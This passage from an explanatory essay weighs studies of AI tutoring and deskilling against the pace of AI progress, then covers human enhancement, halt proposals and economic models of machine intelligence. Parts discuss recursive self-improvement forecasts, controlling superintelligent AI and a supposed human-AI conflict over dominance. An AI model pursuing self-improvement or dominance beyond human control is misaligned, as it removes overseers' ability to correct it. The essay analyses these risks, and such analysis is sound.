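Trials of AI tutoring also show gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, learners who saw ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems gained 17 per cent, against less than 2 per cent for learners with no help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. However, having no help is an easy comparison to beat.

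Kestin and colleagues (2025) had each of 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent less time. The researchers gave the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal them one step at a time. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight after each, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

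A six-week World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025, tested Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions guided by teachers. Secondary-school students who took part scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used older and newer versions of ChatGPT, though it may have missed a small difference. This suggests that AI can improve quickly without the students who use it learning any faster.

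### Answers on demand

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers. All then took a test without AI.

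Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those working alone but scored 17 per cent lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more, and did no better or worse on the test than those working alone. Success during practice was therefore a very poor guide to learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

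The study covered one school for one term. The two chatbots also differed in more than whether they gave answers or hints. Ordinary ChatGPT got about half the problems wrong, whereas the researchers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer experiments with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to every problem, so bad answers can't explain the results. The largest experiment recruited 667 American adults, who worked through 11 fraction problems with or without the assistant, then three more without it. People who had just lost the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. In a reading-comprehension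 experiment with 201 recruits, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and people who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the questions, against 1 per cent for the others.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. However, they tested people within minutes of removing the AI assistant. The participants were paid the same whatever they scored, so some may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, not because they had become less able.

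People's later scores varied with how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the fraction problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. An assistant they didn't use can hardly have made them better, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although their scores on an easy pretest were not significantly higher. The people who asked for hints may also have been more able or more motivated than those who asked for answers.

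### Programmers and essay writers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards without AI, it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill programmers need to check AI-written code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

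Recordings of their screens showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
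| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. The experiment also measured only what people had learned within about an hour.

A study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT attracted far more publicity, though its evidence was weaker. The researchers asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18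 in each of the other groups. The researchers called the suspected long-term harm "cognitive debt".

The memory result is unsurprising, because people remember little of a text they didn't write. The claim about lasting harm depends on a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 people took part, nine in each group. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already done so three times. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, because a brain can show less activity when it is working less or when the task has become easier. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but not that using ChatGPT damages the brain.

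### Doctors who got used to assistance

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced such systems at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI before and after the change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

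All the doctors were experienced, so they lost existing skill rather than failing to learn it. But researchers did not randomly choose which doctors were exposed to AI, and patients or workloads may have changed at the same time. The Hospitalist reports that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Chance alone could produce that pattern, because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after results like this one as a reason for further research, not as proof.

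A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. Experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, with no significant change.

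Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using it. This is plausible, but the trial was too small to confirm it. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Less experienced doctors also gained ordinary practice during the trial, which ran for more than three years, and this could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes a three-year Japanese study in which unassisted detection did not decline, but ordinary practice could have hidden a loss in that study too.

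### Who keeps learning

Who benefits from AI depends on more than experience. Weaker chess players gained the most from computers, but senior lawyers gained the most in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that Yao describes. When they later worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but their scores were more often either good or poor. The researchers think that AI helped some juniors learn faster and took the place of learning for others. Beginners have more to learn from an explanation, but they also miss more practice and find it harder to tell when the explanation is wrong.

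Hints from AI seem less likely than answers to weaken people's skills. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reaches a similar conclusion about AI mentors for disadvantaged students, which can support learning when they withhold answers and ask about strategy instead. There is less evidence that it helps to attempt a problem before seeing the AI's answer. Go players fit this idea, since they make their own moves and can study the program's suggestions afterwards. But the two programmers with the highest quiz scores got the code first and worked to understand it later, so the effort may matter more than its timing.

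People also need a reason to make the effort. Go professionals have one because they must play their matches without AI. Yao studied whether such a requirement matters among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly less after ChatGPT's release. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 6 per cent smaller than average. Among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the pattern was not significantly linked to improvement. Among those who entered in the AI era and reached the main university finals, people whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended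 to do better in the finals.

These people may have learned from AI because they expected a contest without it. It is at least as likely that the qualifying rounds removed those who had not learned, which is the explanation Yao favours. Most jobs involve no such contest, and an employee who can always use AI has less reason to spend an extra hour understanding its answer, especially if the employer pays for finished work.

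People can still learn at work while using AI. Yao also cites a study of call-centre staff whose AI assistant sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had used it handled chats faster than they had before getting it.

### Measuring amplification apart from delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish two ways of working with AI. In amplification, a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and the person's own ability holds steady or improves. In delegation, the AI does most of the work and the person's ability declines. An employer who looks only at finished work can't tell which is happening. The paper proposes measuring joint results and unaided ability separately.

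Their measure of joint gain is

(joint performance − better partner's performance) ÷ better partner's performance.

If an engineer diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, an AI 80 per cent and the two together 92 per cent, the gain over the AI alone is (92 − 80) ÷ 80, or 15 per cent. The other main measure, drift, is the change in the engineer's unaided score over time. To find it, the employer has to switch the AI off occasionally. If the unaided score fell from 70 to 64 per cent in a year while the joint score stayed at 92, the joint score would not show the 6-point loss.

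Di Santi and Florida tested the measures on 1,000 simulated workers. When the workers always used AI, their joint results matched the AI's, and they lost almost all their own skill. When they used it half the time, they kept much more skill, and joint results in one typical setting were about 3 per cent below the AI's. Without AI, they kept the most skill but performed about 27 per cent worse than the AI. Joint results can therefore stay good even when workers lose their skills, though in this model those workers then add nothing to the results.

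Di Santi and Florida built the loss of skill into their simulation, so it is not evidence that real people lose skill in this way. They assumed that skills fade with disuse and that workers learn almost 50 times as fast from a task done alone as from the same task done with AI. They also assumed at first that a worker who used AI handed in the AI's answer unchanged, so no setting could produce a joint gain. When they let human skill improve the AI's answer, gains appeared in 46 per cent of runs, but never when the AI was 90 per cent reliable. This matches the experiments in which a stronger AI partner made synergy harder to achieve.

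The simulation also shows that measuring drift alone can be misleading. In the runs where workers always used AI, drift was close to zero by the end, presumably because they had hardly any skill left to lose. An employer who started testing then would see stable scores and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The level of unaided skill therefore matters too, and someone has to record it before workers start using AI.

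### Growing up with AI

Hardly anyone is collecting such records for whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure what people learn but involve few people, while AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not show what they learn. Even in small experiments, it is hard to stop participants from using AI. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's programming study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

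The biggest gap in the research concerns children. An adult who stops doing arithmetic may lose some skill, but a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, which builds on them. No study has followed a generation that grew up with capable AI. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 will turn 18 around 2034, and by then researchers may find it hard to recruit a comparison group that grew up without it.

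## Comparing the speed of human enhancement with the speed of AI progress

Every known way of making people smarter, other than giving them AI tools, is slow, is unproven or has only a small effect. In about two years, AI models went from completing software tasks that take a person a few minutes to completing ones that take a working day or more. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 could start work as a researcher in about 2052, but even a fairly cautious forecaster expects full automation by around 2040. People who use AI can speed up much sooner, but only until the work they still do themselves limits how fast they can go.

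### The routes side by side

The gains in this table come from very different kinds of evidence, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Route | Gain | Delay | What limits it | Can people repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better food, health and schooling | About 29 IQ points in a century | Decades, because children have to grow up | Rich countries have little deprivation left to remove | Mostly not |
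| Embryo selection | 6 or 7 points predicted, with ten embryos | About 25 years | How much one couple's embryos differ | Once a generation |
| Drugs | Up to about 3 points' worth, mainly in memory | Hours | Harder problems may not benefit | No, each dose wears off |
| Brain implants | None shown in healthy people's reasoning | Unknown | The brain's own speed | Engineers can upgrade the device but not the brain |
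| Institutions and culture | Very large, but with no IQ equivalent | Years to centuries | Coordination, and ideas that get harder to find | Yes, with ever more people |
| AI tools | 0.64 standard deviations over working alone, in experiments up to 2023 | Minutes to days | The share of work people must still do | With each better model |

Over long periods, it matters a great deal whether a gain can be repeated. A gain of 3 points every year would match a one-off gain of 30 points after ten years, and nothing in the table raises people's own abilities at that rate. AI tools improve every few months, but the improvement is in the machine, and everyone else who buys the new model gets it too.

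### A unit that people and machines share

We can't settle the comparison with IQ points, because an IQ score only ranks people against one another. AI scores have similar problems, and different measures can give conflicting results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, on a scale unrelated to IQ.

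The time people need for a task is a better basis for comparison. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, times human experts on software tasks and then sees which ones a model can do. If a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, its 50 per cent time horizon is 12 hours. The model may need far less time to do them.

This puts a human enhancement and a new AI model on roughly the same scale. Suppose a drug made every engineer 20 per cent faster. A 12-hour task would then take 10 hours, so the model's horizon would drop from 12 hours to 10 even though the model hadn't changed. If horizons double every four months, new models would make up the difference in about a month (4 × log₂ 1.2 = 1.05). If the drug doubled engineers' speed instead, this would take four months.

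However, equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons also can't capture the most valuable thing enhanced people might do, solving problems that nobody can solve now, because those problems have no human completion time to measure.

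### The pace of AI in late 2026

METR first estimated that AI models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can handle, doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a later estimate for recent models of a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, 180 times as long.

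The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had only guessed the human times for some of those (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

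In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The models were much less impressive on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement may have lagged behind because training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer.

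AI is improving at some kinds of research judgement, however. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Choosing the next step in an existing project is a narrower task than designing a new evaluation, so the two results don't really conflict.

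AI progress may also be speeding up because AI now does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

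Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

1. Models improve through better training methods and through more computing power. Suppose methods used to supply 60 per cent of progress and computing 40 per cent (invented shares). For total progress to double with no change in the growth of computing, methods must improve (2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 2.7 times as fast.
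2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't change, labour must increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold.

When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This lends some support to the tenfold figure, but self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra calls that figure very uncertain.

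In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) A few months of ratings by Anthropic's own models is limited evidence for that forecast, although the rise was very steep.

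OpenAI's figures come from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, and pretraining loss is its logarithm, so lower is better for both. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this kind of prediction produces the intelligence that other training methods mostly harness. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

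The steep fall in loss may be partly due to a backlog. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up this stage of training, then applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing power all at once. If so, loss won't keep falling this steeply. Loss also misses a great deal. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. That training accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

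Other evidence of acceleration is mixed. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. But it found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

Naam (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that on 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work in the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

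A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work were also doubling every four months, they would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong by much more than 20 months.

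### Twenty-five years of growing up

An embryo selected in 2027 could become a newly qualified researcher in about 2052. Better schooling for young children would take nearly as long to produce better researchers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. A baby conceived when the forecast was published would also be born in 2027.

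The forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of a doubling, or 2^0.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3 times, which would make the forecast look much weaker. But some well-informed forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

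The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, when the child would be about 12. A median leaves even odds of a later date, so on Erdil's view the child could still grow up before full automation.

Slow progress on real work could lead to a similar date. If the horizon inside OpenAI is 12 minutes and doubles only once a year, at most a third of METR's recent benchmark rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 13 doublings, around 2040. Extrapolating a trend that far is unreliable. Still, embryo selection could affect the race only if AI progress slows a great deal or stops.

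### How fast people can go with AI

Adults who want to keep up now have to do it by using AI. Suppose people must do a share h of a project at their usual speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The project then takes h + (1 − h)/s of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s).

As the AI gets faster, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. If people must do half the work, the project can go at most twice as fast. If they must do a tenth, the limit is 10 times, and if a hundredth, 100 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

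If a project used to need 100 hours of human work and people must still do 10 of them, an AI that works 100 times as fast can do the other 90 hours' work in 0.9 hours. The project then takes 10.9 hours, and people account for 92 per cent of that time.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| Make the AI ten times faster again | 10.1 hours | 9.9 times |
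| Make the people 20 per cent faster | 9.2 hours | 10.8 times |
| Give the AI half of the people's remaining work | 6.0 hours | 16.8 times |

Human enhancement helps more here than a faster AI would. But the manager gains most by moving work from people to the AI, as long as the AI can do it well enough. Anyone under pressure to finish first will be tempted to do the same.

Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, which prompted a discussion of the same limit. If programmers used to spend half their time on things other than code, faster coding can at most double what they produce, assuming extra code can't make up for a shortage of anything else. In Cotra's less strict calculation, more labour can partly compensate for limited computing power. Most real work is probably somewhere between these extremes. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling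 assumptions.

AI working alone faces similar limits. If waiting to see how patients respond takes up a fifth of a drug project, even an infinitely fast AI can make the project only five times as fast. People are at less of a disadvantage in fields where both they and AI have to wait for real-world results. AI research may not be one of those fields, at least for now, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

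### The hope of merging

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including AI, biological enhancement, brain implants and better organisations. He thought biological enhancement could probably produce people well beyond today's best minds, but machines had far more potential. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Engineers can also copy a program, edit it and give it more hardware. Comparing firing rates with clock speeds is crude, because a brain does a huge number of things at once, but the advantages of copying and editing don't depend on that comparison.

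Others have hoped that people will merge with machines instead of having to compete with them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect people's thinking to computers, and most human intelligence to be non-biological by the 2040s. Elon Musk's similar case for Neuralink depends on a faster connection between brains and computers, though bandwidth does not seem to be what limits people.

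The 1/h limit also applies to a merged mind. The biological part slows the rest down if it has to be involved in every decision, and if it doesn't, the machine part could do the same work without it. Kurzweil could reply that the machine part would be as much the person as the brain is, much as Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind. That may be a reasonable view of personal identity, but it would not make the biological part more useful.

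Sam Altman gave a different reason for merging in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He thought that people and AI would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, and that a merger was probably the best outcome. He used "merger" broadly, to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and believed that phones and social media had already started the process. His argument doesn't require people to be as capable as the machine, but it assumes the combined system will pursue the person's goals, which neither electrodes nor friendship guarantees.

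Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think enhanced humans will fail to keep up with AI. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they compare enhanced people to "cyborg horses" built in 1908 to compete with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. Someone might eventually build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but the racing car would arrive well before it, even if work on the horse began 20 years before the first mass-market car. The horse's engineers would have to solve most of the car's problems and also work out how to connect the machinery to a horse. They also expect that if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million.

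The analogy works well for raw performance, but people, unlike horses, have a say in whether their competition gets built. They can still decide what AI to build and how quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and their own proposal depends on people having that choice.

### Enhancing people during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop AI research and development and to enhance human intelligence. They think smarter people might find a way out of the danger, for instance by working out how to build superintelligent machines safely, but would not compete with such machines. They say enhancement is no substitute for the halt.

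The first problem is how long the halt would have to last. Embryo selection would need about 25 years to produce its first researchers, and few of them would be exceptional. Among 10,000 children of average parents, about 13 would normally have an IQ above 145, and choosing each child from ten embryos would raise that to about 40. Repeated selection in the laboratory might do far more. If it added 30 points and people varied as much as they do now, about 1,600 of the 10,000 would be above 145. But that method doesn't work yet, so the halt would have to last long enough to develop it, show that it was safe and raise the children.

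No leading AI company has proposed anything like that. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a temporary, verifiable slowdown or pause, to give society and safety research time to catch up. Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, is for each company to stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. In both cases, adults who are already trained would do the research. Hiring safety researchers and giving them good tools would therefore help more during a pause of a few years than any biological enhancement.

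Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote. If neuroscientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts and skills, AI researchers might use the partial findings before anyone could enhance a person with them.

A halt would reduce this danger but might not remove it. Governments can monitor large computing centres much more easily than researchers' ideas. Suppose they banned all training runs above a certain size, and better methods halved the computing needed for a dangerous model every year. After ten years, such a model would need about a thousandth as much (1/2¹⁰), and the ban would have to cover far smaller computers. Enhanced researchers could speed up this decline. Lorica reports a similar concern at Anthropic that if only pretraining were limited, companies could use the time to find better training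 methods.

Bostrom discussed this trade-off in *Superintelligence* and was cautiously in favour of enhancement. He expected it to speed up work on both AI and controlling AI, but thought control might benefit more. AI developers can learn a lot by trial and error, whereas controlling a superintelligent machine depends more on foresight because a single mistake could be catastrophic. This is plausible as far as ability goes, but talented researchers today also choose their work according to pay, prestige and curiosity, and raising their IQ wouldn't increase the pay for safety research.

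The objection matters more for some routes than for others. Without a halt, children selected as embryos would grow up too late to speed up AI much, whatever field they chose. The objection applies much more to AI tools, which AI companies already use. Enhancing people would be safest during a halt that banned research into better training methods as well as large computers, though the research ban would be much harder to enforce.

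## Economic models of human intelligence as a commodity

If a machine can think as well as a person, employers should pay the person no more than the machine costs. That cost depends on whether computing capacity or useful work runs out first, so it need not be close to zero. While computing is scarce, people can still earn a wage by doing work that would otherwise use it. If computing is plentiful and AI can work alone, people earn money for thinking only by solving problems that the AI can't. Any advantage from enhancement then lasts only until the AI catches up.

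### The argument

The commoditisation argument has three premises:

1. Machines can do the same mental work as people.
2. Companies can add more machines almost without limit.
3. Buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work.

If all three are true, pay for human thinking should fall towards the machine's cost.

Sam Altman described a business based on a similar idea on 11 March 2026. He predicted that intelligence will be a utility like electricity or water, which people will buy from OpenAI "on a meter" (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He also wants it to be "too cheap to meter", which is a different outcome, because anything sold on a meter has a price. Altman warned that if there is too little computing capacity, the price will get very high and intelligence will go mainly to rich people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits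 AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that Altman also expects the balance of power between workers and owners to change if people can't outwork a computer chip, and that Altman doesn't think anyone knows what to do about it.

Altman's forecast is partly a sales pitch, because he sells the product. He also described a product less uniform than electricity, with small, cheap models for some jobs and perhaps billions of dollars of computing for a single valuable problem.

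The three premises don't determine the machine's cost, which also depends on how much other work there is for the machines to do. Computers that can translate documents can do other jobs too, and if a drug company would pay £30 an hour for them, nobody would rent them to a translation agency for £2.

### When compute or problems run short

Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) works out this price using a model built on Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). Each person has a knowledge level, z, between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve. The AI's level is z_AI. Anyone with more knowledge can solve every problem that someone with less can, and a solved problem is worth 1. People and AI agents who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person or agent for help, which takes some of the helper's time.

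Suppose the AI's knowledge, z_AI, is 0.6 and there are more problems than the available compute can attempt. An AI agent working alone produces 0.6 on average, so renting one costs 0.6. Everyone can find work because there are always more problems to attempt. A person with the same knowledge as the AI earns 0.6, and nobody earns less than they could produce alone.

People who know more than the AI can earn much more by handling only the problems it fails to solve. Suppose each agent attempts one problem a day and fails 40 per cent of the time, and each request for help takes half a person's working day. One person can then support 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 agents. If that person has a z of 0.95, the team produces 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. Renting the agents costs 5 × 0.6 = 3, which leaves 1.75 for the person.

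In this version of the model, Ide and Talamàs find that introducing AI raises people's total income, but not everyone's. Someone with exactly the AI's level of knowledge always loses. The most knowledgeable people gain in their main case, provided the AI can't solve everything, and the least knowledgeable gain if the AI is good enough.

The result changes if there is more compute than there are problems and AI is autonomous, meaning it can attempt a problem without any human action. Some agents are then idle, so the rent for an agent falls to zero. Whoever controls a problem, such as a company with customers to serve, can get an expected 0.6 from it by using an agent at no charge. Garicano concludes that everyone with less knowledge than the AI becomes unemployed. More knowledgeable people still handle the AI's failures, but most of the income goes to the owners of the problems.

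If compute is plentiful but every problem still needs a person to make a judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, the rent is again zero. People are now the scarce resource, so all the income goes to them. Their pay becomes more equal because free AI helps the less knowledgeable most. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI reads scans but a person remains responsible.

Altman's two phrases therefore have opposite implications for many workers. If AI can work alone, people who know less than the AI are better off while intelligence is still expensive enough to meter.

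### The cost of posing a problem

The number of problems isn't fixed, because entrepreneurs can look for more. To turn a vague need, such as better care for an elderly parent, into a problem an AI can attempt, someone has to specify the job, supply the data, arrange a way to check the result and make it safe to pay for. Garicano calls the cost of these steps C.

If C is less than z_AI, the rental price of compute is z_AI − C. Suppose z_AI is 0.6 and C is 0.4. If an agent cost only 0.1 to rent, an entrepreneur could expect a profit of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 on each new problem. Entrepreneurs would keep posing problems and competing for agents until the rent reached 0.2, eliminating the profit. If C is 0.7, each new problem loses money even with free compute, so nobody poses any and the rent is zero. In that case, if AI is autonomous and there is more compute than existing problems can use,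 people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

In this model, better AI can raise the pay of people who know less than it does. With C at 0.4, someone with a z of 0.6 earns 0.2 when the AI's z is also 0.6. If the AI improves to 0.8, the rent rises to 0.4 and that person can earn 0.32 with the AI's help, because the compute they save by solving a problem alone is worth more.

Garicano concludes that mass redundancy requires autonomous AI, more compute than problems, and a high cost of posing new ones. This usefully corrects the simple argument, but it assumes that the thousandth new problem is as valuable as the first. Entrepreneurs will probably pose the most valuable problems first. In the example, once a new solution is worth less than two-thirds of the original value, the AI's expected output falls below 0.4 and posing more problems is no longer profitable. How long wages hold up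 therefore depends on how many unmet needs are still worth paying to meet.

### What enhancement buys

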